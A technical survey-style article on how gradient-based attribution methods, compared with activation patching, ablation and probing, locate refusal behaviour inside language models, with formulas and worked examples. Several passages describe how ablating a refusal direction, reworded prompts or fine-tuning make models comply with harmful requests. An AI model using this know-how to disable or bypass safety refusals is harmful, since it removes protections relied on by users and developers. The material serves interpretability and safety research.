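# How reliably gradient-based attribution locates refusal in language models

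## What refusal is inside a language model, and four ways to look for it

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request, usually because its developers trained it to treat such requests as harmful. Researchers want to know which parts of a model produce this behaviour so they can understand it and make it harder to bypass. Many start with gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that use derivatives to estimate how much each part of a neural network contributes to an output. These methods need little compute because one calculation scores every part of the network at once. But the scores are estimates, and people sometimes mean different things when they ask where refusal happens.

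### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector, a running list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, an idea that the course notes of the Bau Lab trace to a post by the AI company Anthropic. The vector starts as a stored embedding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network, with thousands of units known as neurons, processes each position on its own. Leaving out details such as normalisation, one layer does this to the vector x at position i:

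$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attention}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{FeedForward}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

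A site is a layer, or a component such as an attention head or a neuron, at a given token position. Its activation is the set of numbers that appears there in a particular run. All the layers write to the same vector, so an early head can affect the reply directly or through the many later components that read what it wrote. This is a large part of why behaviours are hard to locate.

Chat models receive each request inside a template, in which special marker tokens show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists a different set of markers for each of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. The markers after the request are of special interest because the model processes them last before its first word, and attention can carry information from the whole request to them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong safety signals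 in the activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn.

The gradient at a site measures how fast a single number the model produces, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", would change if the activation there changed slightly. One backward pass, working from the output back through the layers, computes the gradient at every site.

### Refusal as trained behaviour

Models that have only learned to predict text do not refuse reliably. Developers add this behaviour afterwards by fine-tuning on example replies and then training on preferences between replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied what this training changes. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a 7B Gemma model opened 96.7% with "I am unable". The trained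 models' predictions differed most from those of their base versions over the first few tokens of the reply.

The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to help with something harmful and then stops, and preference training scores the model's own replies, which soon all open with a refusal. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to change later tokens.

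This regularity lets researchers reduce refusal to a refusal score, usually the logits of typical refusal openings minus those of compliant ones. The regularity still mostly holds. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 8,512 refusals from seven models, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4, and only 31 opened as if to comply and then explicitly declined. But a list of known refusal phrases missed 715 of the 8,512, about 8%, mostly because the reply began by deflecting ("I'm here to provide factual information") or objecting to the request, or because it refused in unlisted words. A score based only on "sorry" and "cannot" will undercount such refusals.

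In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, the first word is less informative about refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 began the vast majority of their responses to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in refusal. The activation at the first token can still predict refusal. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the activation at the first token of the reasoning, in four reasoning models, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. It scored 0.84 to 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random refusal above a random compliance (0.5 is guessing). A classifier given the token itself instead of the activation scored near chance.

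Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in one distilled reasoning model depended on the text of the chain of thought as well as on the residual stream. For such models, a score taken at the first token can cover only part of the refusal behaviour.

### The refusal direction

The best-known result on how refusal works inside language models comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activations on harmless requests from the mean activations on harmful ones, which gives a direction in the residual stream. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed, and they refused harmless requests when it was added. For example, one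 model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The paper describes refusal as "mediated" by this direction because both removing and adding it changed whether the models refused.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Arditi and colleagues call it "more of an existence proof" and say the direction's meaning is unclear, since it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. The result also doesn't show which heads and neurons write refusal along that direction, because all the layers share the residual stream.

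Later work complicates the claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found whole families of directions able to mediate refusal, and another from the same year that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues revise the claim most directly in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026). They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer questions that are too vague, and to answer questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two such directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for the same kind of refusal, estimated from different prompts, had a similarity of about 0.95 or higher, so sampling noise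 does not explain the differences between kinds.

Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions made it refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. Some of that similarity is a ceiling effect, because the main comparison uses pushes so strong that the models refuse almost every prompt, but the trade-off looked much the same with weaker pushes. The directions differed in how the model refused. In Gemma, every sampled refusal cited the model's limits as an AI when the push was along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics when it was along the direction for inappropriate topics. The split was much less clean in Llama-3-8B. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into sparse features, each active on only some inputs, and found a small core that all kinds of refusal share, plus a long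 tail of features tied to a particular style or subject. Their three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones are built the same way.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, report compatible results with tighter controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on a common topic: one that a model should refuse because it cannot know the answer, one that it should refuse for safety, and a near-identical answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. That is higher than most of the figures from Joad and colleagues, perhaps because the prompts match so closely and perhaps because it is a peak value. The two kinds of refusal differed markedly only in the last layers, which Son and colleagues describe as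 committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later.

The choice of contrast pair therefore matters. A contrast pair is two matched prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers, whose activations the researcher compares. A pair about weapons and a pair about unanswerable questions will both pick up the shared core, but each will also pick up features unrelated to the other kind of refusal.

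### Four methods

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works that use interpretation methods for safety. Four methods matter most for refusal.

A gradient score estimates a site's importance from the derivative of the refusal score. The simplest version uses the derivative alone, while attribution patching multiplies it by the difference in activation between the two prompts of a contrast pair. Gradient scores don't require intervening in the model, so the method scales to every site.

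Activation patching does intervene on the model. While running the model on one prompt, the researcher replaces the activation at a single site with the activation from the same site on the other prompt, then measures how much the refusal score changes. Each site requires a separate run.

Ablation removes a site's contribution by setting it to zero or an average or by removing one direction from it, and again measures the change. It needs no second prompt, but it can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

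Probing does not change the model. A probe is a simple classifier, like the one Ri and colleagues trained, that is trained to predict a property such as harmfulness from the model's activations. High accuracy means the information is present at that site, but does not show whether later parts of the model use it.

### Four meanings of "where"

Someone who asks where a model computes refusal may want to know where harm can be read, and probes tend to detect it at almost every layer. Howard and colleagues fitted a probe for ten categories of harm to Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the prompt. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 at the first layer and 0.94 at the best one. They also converted the residual stream at each layer into logits to see when "sorry" became the model's leading prediction in 17 refusals. This happened only about four-fifths of the way through the model's 28 layers. Neither result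 shows where refusal is determined, and Howard and colleagues say the second "does not identify a causal refusal decision point".

The plain gradient measures how much a small change at a site would move the output, but people can easily read too much into it. Suppose a site has a steep gradient but the same activation on both prompts of a contrast pair. A small change there would alter the refusal score, yet the site doesn't cause the model to refuse one prompt and answer the other.

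Researchers usually want to know which parts of the model produce refusal in a normal run. Activation patching and ablation test this directly. When Son and colleagues ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the signal specific to knowledge-based refusal, the signal fell much further than when they ablated random heads, which is reasonable evidence that those heads help to produce it. Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, and a model with such backups may keep refusing after it loses a part that normally produces refusal. Attribution patching estimates what activation patching would show. The estimate is good only if the refusal score changes at about the same rate throughout the shift from one activation to the other.

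Finally, a developer may want to know where in the model a defence would hold up against attack. None of the four methods can settle that. It requires testing the same defence at the chosen site and at other sites, against an attacker who knows about it. Some researchers look for "safety regions" in the weights instead of the activations. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reviews this search and notes that further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safeguards.

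*First Token Matters* shows how much the answer to this question can differ from the answers to the others. Yang, Yu and colleagues used a gradient method to find heads linked to refusal, built refusal directions from them, and saw the signal collapse in reasoning models at the first generated token. They then trained a single extra token to insert at that point. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 37.3% to 2.2% for plain harmful requests and from 62.0% to 25.3% for automatically optimised attack prompts. They suspect that such attack prompts act earlier, on the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful.

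## Setting up the measurement and calculating gradient scores

Calculating a gradient score for refusal requires choosing a quantity to differentiate, a pair of prompts to compare and a set of sites to rank. Published studies make these choices differently, and each choice can change which sites rank highest.

### The refusal score

The simplest refusal score tracks one token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a token that opens each model's most frequent refusals. This is "I" for Llama-3.1-8B (as in "I cannot") and either "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B (as in "I cannot" or "As a language model").

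Other studies also subtract the logits of tokens that open a compliant reply. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, take the difference between two averages:

$$F(X) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} z_t(X) \; - \; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} z_t(X)$$

Here z_t(X) is the logit of token t at the first position of the reply to prompt X. R is a small set of refusal tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", and A is a small set of compliant ones, such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive F means the model leans towards refusing. Averaging over several tokens allows for different wordings. It also keeps F a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final vector, as each logit is, so any curvature in the relationship between a site and F comes from the model's own layers.

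Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, combine the tokens in another way:

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} \; - \; \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

C is the set of compliant tokens. G is the log of the ratio of the refusal openings' total probability to that of the compliant ones. F and G can give high scores to different sites. Suppose the refusal list has two tokens, with logits of 10 and 2, and an attention head raises the second from 2 to 4. The average rises by 1, but the log-sum rises by only 0.002 because the model would still almost never pick that token. G therefore more closely reflects what the model is likely to write, while F also gives weight to heads that promote refusal wordings the model rarely uses.

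A score based on logit differences avoids a problem with probabilities, whose gradients shrink as they approach 0 or 1. In a choice between two tokens, the derivative of one token's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. With a probability-based score, a prompt that the model almost always refuses therefore produces tiny gradients at every site, and prompts with a refusal probability closer to 0.5 dominate any average.

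The compliant list is harder to get right than the refusal list, because helpful replies can start in so many ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse, its most common first tokens were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%), so a list with only "Sure" and "Here" would have missed most of the compliant answers. Liu and colleagues suggest generating five replies in each condition and collecting the first tokens. When they used a different refusal token, they got a largely different set of top neurons. Foo and Lee fixed their lists before running any interventions, so they couldn't pick the tokens that gave the neatest result.

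Longer phrases are more specific but miss more refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores the log-probability of the whole phrase "I can't", which covers about 88% of the refusals in its labelled replies from a small Llama model.

Some sites write strongly towards many words at once, which a researcher could mistake for refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) checks for this by comparing how strongly the attention and feed-forward layers write towards the refusal tokens with how strongly they write towards 16 control vocabularies of the same size. Half of the control vocabularies contain random tokens, and the other half contain random tokens whose output vectors match those of the refusal tokens in length. A ratio near one means that the layers write no more strongly towards refusal tokens than towards arbitrary ones. The check needs no new prompts and would suit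 any gradient ranking.

### Contrast pairs

In an ideal contrast pair, the prompts differ only in whether the model should refuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for a list of steps, one for building a bomb and one for building a cake. The prompts share every other word, so any difference in activation must start at "bomb" or "cake". Their positions also line up, which matters because patching swaps activations between the same positions in two runs. But few real harmful requests have such a close harmless counterpart, and pairs built from one template cover only a narrow part of what the model refuses.

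Looser pairs cover a wider range of requests, but the prompts in each pair differ in more than harmfulness. Foo and Lee studied models that attach a speech front end to a text model. They paired 588 harmful prompts, across 14 categories of harm, with benign prompts on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. But the benign prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands, so the pairs also differed in form.

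Foo and Lee measured how much this mattered. They calculated a refusal direction from the pairs at a middle layer of one model, and removing it lowered the refusal score by 7.10. They then recalculated the direction using naturally phrased benign prompts from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and removing the new direction lowered the score by only 1.79. The model, layer and score were the same, so the choice of benign prompts alone changed the effect fourfold. The order of the layers depended less on the prompts, as removing the direction at an early layer still changed the score by only 0.03 with the new ones. Although this experiment used ablation, attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the same kind of activation difference, so a poor choice of benign prompts would distort its scores too.

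The choice of contrast seems to affect the ranking of individual neurons more than the ranking of layers. Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of contrast for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claim. Any two kinds shared only 30 to 35 of their top 50 neurons.

Some researchers avoid having to match harmful prompts with harmless ones by comparing two runs on the same text. Yeo and colleagues ran the harmful prompt once normally and once with the refusal direction removed, and used the second run in place of a harmless prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) also compares runs with and without a refusal direction. Every position lines up because the text is the same. But the researcher has chosen in advance how the runs differ, so the scores show which sites respond to that direction and may not show how the model gets from the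 words of a request to a refusal.

Another option is to compare each activation with zero, which requires no second run. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* for data without natural pairs. However, an activation of zero may never occur on a real prompt.

### Which units and which positions

Researchers can score whole layers, attention heads, single neurons or features that a second network has learned. Larger units take less compute to check afterwards. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) narrowed their search in stages, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They first ran activation patching on every layer. They then used attribution patching to score the heads and feed-forward blocks in the five layers with the largest effects, and finally ran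 activation patching on the feed-forward blocks and the five top-scoring heads. A head in an early layer that detects the harmful word can't appear in the final ranking if its layer isn't among those five.

The size of the unit also affects how stable and specific the ranking is. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared heads and feed-forward blocks with single neurons in five models on six tasks, which included addition and science questions but not refusal. For each task, they collected the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

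For heads and blocks, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's list was in the shared set, so the ranking barely depended on the prompt. But removing another task's shared set hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. For neurons, a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's list was shared, but removing the shared neurons hurt their own task far more than other tasks.

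If refusal behaves like these tasks, a short list of heads that recurs on every harmful prompt may consist mostly of heads the model needs for everything. A researcher could test this by ranking heads for an unrelated task and checking how much the two lists overlap.

It matters where in the feed-forward network the researcher reads the activation. Arora and colleagues compared the neurons with the network's output, which mixes the neurons before it is added to the residual stream. On a subject-verb agreement test in Llama-3.1-8B, they needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output units to reproduce the behaviour. They suggest that this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to carry separate pieces of information.

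Learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the sum only approximates the activation, and a ranking of features can't include anything the autoencoder fails to capture. Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on base models, before any safety training. For Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructed refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, and this rose to 0.98 after they trained the autoencoder further on chat data.

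The last choice is the token position. Many studies use the end of the prompt, just before the reply. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features were most active there, on the template's markers, and that removing the markers sharply reduced this activity. They excluded the first token of the sequence, where activations are abnormally large and nothing harmful has appeared yet. To get one score per head, a researcher can add up its scores at every position, as in Cheng and colleagues' formula. But a head that pushes towards refusal at one position and away from it at another may then score close to zero.

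### Four formulas and what they cost

After making these choices, the researcher runs the model on each prompt, saves the activations, and runs a backward pass from the refusal score. The four methods use the resulting gradients differently. In the formulas below, a is the activation at a site and F is the refusal score as a function of that activation.

Saliency uses the gradient alone. Since an activation is usually a vector, the score is the length of the gradient:

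$$S_{\text{sal}} = \left\lVert \nabla_a F \right\rVert$$

The method needs only one prompt. It takes one forward and one backward pass, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. *GrAInS* (2025), which applies the same idea to input tokens, warns that such gradients can be unstable and can shrink where the output has levelled off. A saliency score also does not account for how far the activation moves between prompts.

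Gradient × activation multiplies the gradient by the activation itself:

$$S_{\text{g×a}} = a \cdot \nabla_a F$$

Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the refusal score would drop if the activation went to zero, and takes the same compute as saliency. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the version for inputs, which multiplies gradients by input values. The comparison with zero is again a problem for refusal, because a site with a large activation on both harmful and harmless prompts can get a high score even if it has nothing to do with the difference between them.

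Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two runs:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a F(a_{\text{start}}) \cdot (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{start}})$$

The starting run is the one in which the researcher calculates the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues used the harmful prompt for this run, so their scores estimate the effect of replacing the harmful activation with the harmless one. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve with a straight line at one point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the largest part of the approximation's error usually comes from the curve's second derivative. Some newer methods estimate this part and correct for it.

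Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, regardless of the number of sites. Activation patching needs a separate run for each site, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Li and Subramani tested, has 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks. Patching each one separately on 256 pairs would take about 304,000 runs, while attribution patching would take 512 forward passes and 256 backward passes. The difference is larger for neurons, which number in the hundreds of thousands.

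Backward passes need more memory, a roughly threefold increase according to Liu and colleagues, who propose a score that needs only forward passes. They multiply the change in a neuron's activation by a fixed number from the model's weights, which measures how strongly the neuron pushes the output towards refusal tokens. This amounts to attribution patching with only the direct path from the neuron to the output, so it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

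Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average along a path. The original method, which *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, moves from a baseline input to the real one. For an activation inside the model, the formula is:

$$S_{\text{IG}} = (a_{\text{harm}} - a_{\text{safe}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a F\big(a_{\text{safe}} + \alpha (a_{\text{harm}} - a_{\text{safe}})\big)\, d\alpha$$

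In practice, an average over a few steps approximates the integral. If only this site's activation is changed, integrating the slope along the whole path gives exactly F(a_harm) − F(a_safe), which is the change that activation patching measures. The only error therefore comes from using too few steps.

Getting that exact result takes a lot of computing, because the researcher has to repeat the steps for each site. With ten steps per attention head, Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of computing on one graphics processor for a single task on a model with 8 billion parameters. A faster version moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and computes the gradients at every site along the way. It needs one forward and one backward pass per step to cover all the sites. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this version as a remedy for cases where the curve is flat at the starting run,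 so that a gradient taken there is too small. Because every site changes at once, however, the result is no longer exactly the effect of patching a single site.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose that the refusal score depends on one neuron's activation a in this way, with everything else in the model unchanged:

$$F(a) = 6\,(1 - e^{-a})$$

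The neuron's activation is 0 on the harmless prompt and 2 on the harmful one. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, as it might if a little evidence of harm were enough to trigger a refusal and further evidence had little effect. The true change between the prompts is F(2) − F(0) = 5.19, which activation patching would measure.

The gradient is 6e^(−a), which equals 6 on the harmless prompt and 0.81 on the harmful one. Starting from the harmless prompt, attribution patching gives 6 × 2 = 12, more than twice the true change of 5.19. Starting from the harmful prompt, it gives 0.81 × (−2) = −1.62, which is negative because replacing the harmful activation with the harmless one lowers the score. This second estimate is less than a third the size of the true change and about a seventh the size of the first estimate, although only the starting run differs.

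Integrated gradients with four steps splits the path from 0 to 2 into four equal parts, with midpoints at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients at these midpoints are 4.67, 2.83, 1.72 and 1.04, which average 2.57. Multiplying the average by 2, the difference between the endpoints, gives 5.13, which is within about 1% of the true change.

| Method | Size of score, gradient from the harmless run | Size of score, gradient from the harmful run | Backward passes |
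|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 6.00 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.00 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 12.00 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, four midpoints | 5.13 | 5.13 | 4 |
| True change | 5.19 | 5.19 | none |

An error like this can change the ranking. Suppose a second neuron has a linear effect on the refusal score and a true change of 4. Attribution patching estimates exactly 4 whether the gradient comes from the harmless run or the harmful one. The curved neuron has a larger true change, 5.19, and it ranks first when the gradient comes from the harmless run. When the gradient comes from the harmful run, its estimate is only 1.62 and it ranks second. Using only harmful prompts for the gradient, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would therefore underrate any site whose effect had levelled off by the time the model was about to refuse. If the curve bent the other way,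 with a threshold that the harmful prompt only just crossed, the gradient from the harmless run would give the underestimate.

The result also depends on where in each part the gradient is taken. With four steps, taking the gradients at the end of each part (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) gives 4.00, while taking them at the midpoints gives 5.13. With ten steps, the endpoints give 4.69 and the midpoints give 5.18. Cheng and colleagues use midpoints because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

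### Combining the prompts

A ranking from one pair is weak evidence about refusal in general, so researchers combine scores from many pairs. The simplest method is to average the signed scores. This favours sites whose effect has the same direction on every prompt, but it can miss a site whose effect changes direction. Suppose one head scores +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest, while another scores +1 on all of them. The first head averages 0 and ranks below the second. If researchers use the root mean square instead, the first head scores 3 and ranks above the second.

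Liu and colleagues give evidence that the sign of a neuron's effect matters. When they ranked neurons only by how much the activation changed, ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the extra neurons pushed the opposite way. But their own method takes the root mean square over prompts, which discards the sign. Anyone who uses it to find neurons that promote refusal still has to check the direction of each neuron's effect.

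Some prompts also produce larger scores than others. Nguyen and colleagues divide each activation patching effect by the full difference in refusal score between the two prompts, so a value of 1 means the patch accounts for the whole difference. This makes effects comparable across prompts and models, but it inflates them for pairs with similar refusal scores. An effect of 0.2 on a pair that differs by 0.5 becomes 0.4, while an effect of 1 on a pair that differs by 10 becomes only 0.1.

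Li and Subramani count how often a site reaches the top of the list instead of averaging its scores, which limits the influence of a few extreme prompts. The result depends heavily on the threshold for how many prompts' lists a site must appear in. When they required a head or block to appear in every list instead of half of them, the common set's average share of each list fell to 38.5%. A strict threshold suits a search for components common to all refusals, but it would discard a head that responds only to requests about weapons, for example.

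### Refusal spans more than one token

All these calculations measure how the model is about to begin its reply, but refusal takes several words to express. Howard and colleagues show ten example refusals from Qwen2.5-7B in which "sorry" is the third token and the word that expresses the refusal ("cannot", "can't" or "don't") starts at the seventh. A score based on "I" depends on the model's habit of starting refusals with that word. A site could make "I" more likely because the model is about to apologise or because it is about to write another first-person sentence.

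Changing the score also doesn't always change the reply. Foo and Lee removed a refusal direction in four models, which lowered the first-token score by broadly similar amounts, between 5.6 and 7.7. In one model, 75% of the refusals became harmful answers, and in another none did. This may be partly because some models started with much higher refusal scores, so a similar drop left them further from complying.

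Yeo and colleagues wanted to find a small set of features that cause refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their score was the probability of the first token of a non-refusing reply minus the probability of "I", which they call "merely a proxy" for refusal. They used attribution patching with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over ten steps to get a better estimate than a single gradient gives. This corrects for curvature, but the score still depends only on the first token.

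To deal with the later tokens, they narrowed the candidates in each layer before calculating any gradients, keeping only the few features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, which earlier work had shown to control whole replies. They then averaged each candidate's score over the prompt's tokens, kept the highest-scoring features, and tested them by turning them down while the model wrote a full reply. They used a separate classifier to judge whether the reply was harmful.

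They compared this combination with three simpler ways of choosing features, using 100 prompts from each of three sets of harmful requests. The combination found features that controlled refusal in both models. Attribution patching without the narrowing did much worse. In Gemma, its top features often concerned creativity, programming syntax or similar topics, which could affect the model's first word without affecting whether it refuses. Choosing features only by their similarity to the refusal direction worked in Llama but failed in Gemma.

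The third alternative was to pick the features whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, without using gradients. Turning these features down in Gemma cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62.2% to 23.2%, while the combined method left it at 60.1%. This is good evidence that a large difference in activation is a poor guide to what causes refusal, and that the gradient adds useful information. The comparison of side effects was less one-sided in Llama, where the combined method lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by about four points.

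Yeo and colleagues found that 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in all seven categories of harm they compared. Turning down these common features weakened refusal more than turning down the features specific to a category. The researchers took the common features to represent refusal and the specific ones to represent kinds of harm. Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while turning down random sets of features 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This supports the idea that the model detects a kind of harm and the detection then triggers refusal.

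They also trained classifiers on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on a mix of new plain harmful prompts and reworded harmful prompts that the models had answered. Classifiers were scored as correct on a reworded prompt if they called it harmless, because the model had complied. A classifier that used only refusal features averaged 86% accuracy in Gemma and 75% in Llama, against 68% and 51% for one that used the full activation. On the reworded prompts alone, the figures were 85% and 66%, against 52% and 3%. The results show that the features track whether the model will refuse. They don't show that the features detect harm better, since the full-activation classifier labelled nearly all of the reworded harmful prompts in Llama as harmful.

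The study has two weaknesses as a test of gradient scores. The researchers chose and evaluated the features on the same prompts, because they wanted to know which method finds causes of refusal rather than whether the features generalise. They also kept only candidates close to the refusal direction, so they could not find a cause of refusal that points in a different direction. They acknowledge that the method can only be as good as the direction it starts from.

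Cheng and colleagues account for later tokens more directly by scoring the whole reply. They feed the same reply to the model with and without a refusal direction added or subtracted. Wherever the two runs favour different next tokens, they use the difference between those tokens' logits as the score. They apply integrated gradients with ten steps at each such position, then average over positions and replies. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the connections after the layer where they changed the activations were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. A random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10% in the tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

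They also tried a score based on the model's full distribution over next tokens. It performed about as well as the difference between two logits, which suggests that the choice between these formulas matters little. But when the score is averaged over a reply, sites that only continue a refusal can score as highly as the ones that started it. This is because a model that has already written "I'm sorry, but I" is more likely to go on refusing. Even base models mostly did so in the experiments by Qi and colleagues.

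For reasoning models, the researcher also has to decide which first token to use. Two of the models Nguyen and colleagues trained wrote a block of reasoning before every answer, whether the question was harmful or harmless. The team had to remove this block before they could tell refusals from compliant answers.

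## When gradient scores are wrong, and how to detect and correct it

Attribution patching gave a wrong estimate for the example neuron F(a) because the refusal score did not change at a constant rate as the activation rose. In a full model, estimates based on the slope can also be wrong when an attention head is saturated or when a site's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Researchers have traced all three kinds of error and proposed ways to detect and correct them.

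Nearly all of this work uses tasks other than refusal, and three of them recur. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and must answer "Mary". In Greater-Than, it completes a range of years with a year later than the first. In factual recall, it completes a factual statement, such as one about where the Eiffel Tower is. The answer in these tasks is a single token, and the two prompts in a pair usually differ by one replaced token or a swapped name. A harmful request and its harmless counterpart often differ by much more, and a refusal takes several words. The same errors can occur with refusal because they come from parts that all these models share, but the error rates measured on these tasks may not apply to it.

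### Scores for edges

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Their method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the difference in activation along an edge by the gradient there. To check the scores, they also ran activation patching on the edges of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions.

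The gradient scores agreed poorly with the real effects. A straight line through the scores accounted for 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, so the scores were about twice as large as they should have been. When the researchers moved an edge's activation gradually from one value to the other, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, much like F(a), so the output's initial slope overstated the total change.

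The scores were still useful for ranking edges. On two of three tasks, they were better than an automated search based on activation patching at recovering the edges that earlier researchers had identified by hand. A rough estimate can rank most of the important edges near the top even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong.

Syed and colleagues also describe a case in which the method fails completely. Some researchers score a patch by its KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the normal run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. A refusal score based on logit differences avoids this problem.

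### Saturated attention

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for sites that attribution patching wrongly scores as unimportant, and found many of them in attention heads. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, which gives each earlier position a match score. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weights determine how much the head reads from each position. When one position already has almost all the weight, a small change in a match score barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But patching in a key from another prompt can change the match score enough to move the weight to a different position.

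For example, suppose a head divides its attention between a harmful word and the rest of the prompt. The harmful word's match score is 6 higher than the rest, so it gets a weight of 0.998. In the harmless prompt, the word at that position scores 2 lower than the rest and gets a weight of 0.119. Patching in the harmless key therefore lowers the weight by 0.878. Attribution patching multiplies the 8-point fall in match score by the gradient in the harmful run, which is only 0.0025, so it predicts a drop of 0.02, about 2% of the actual change. Starting from the harmless prompt, the gradient is 0.105 and the predicted rise is 0.84, close to the actual change of 0.878.

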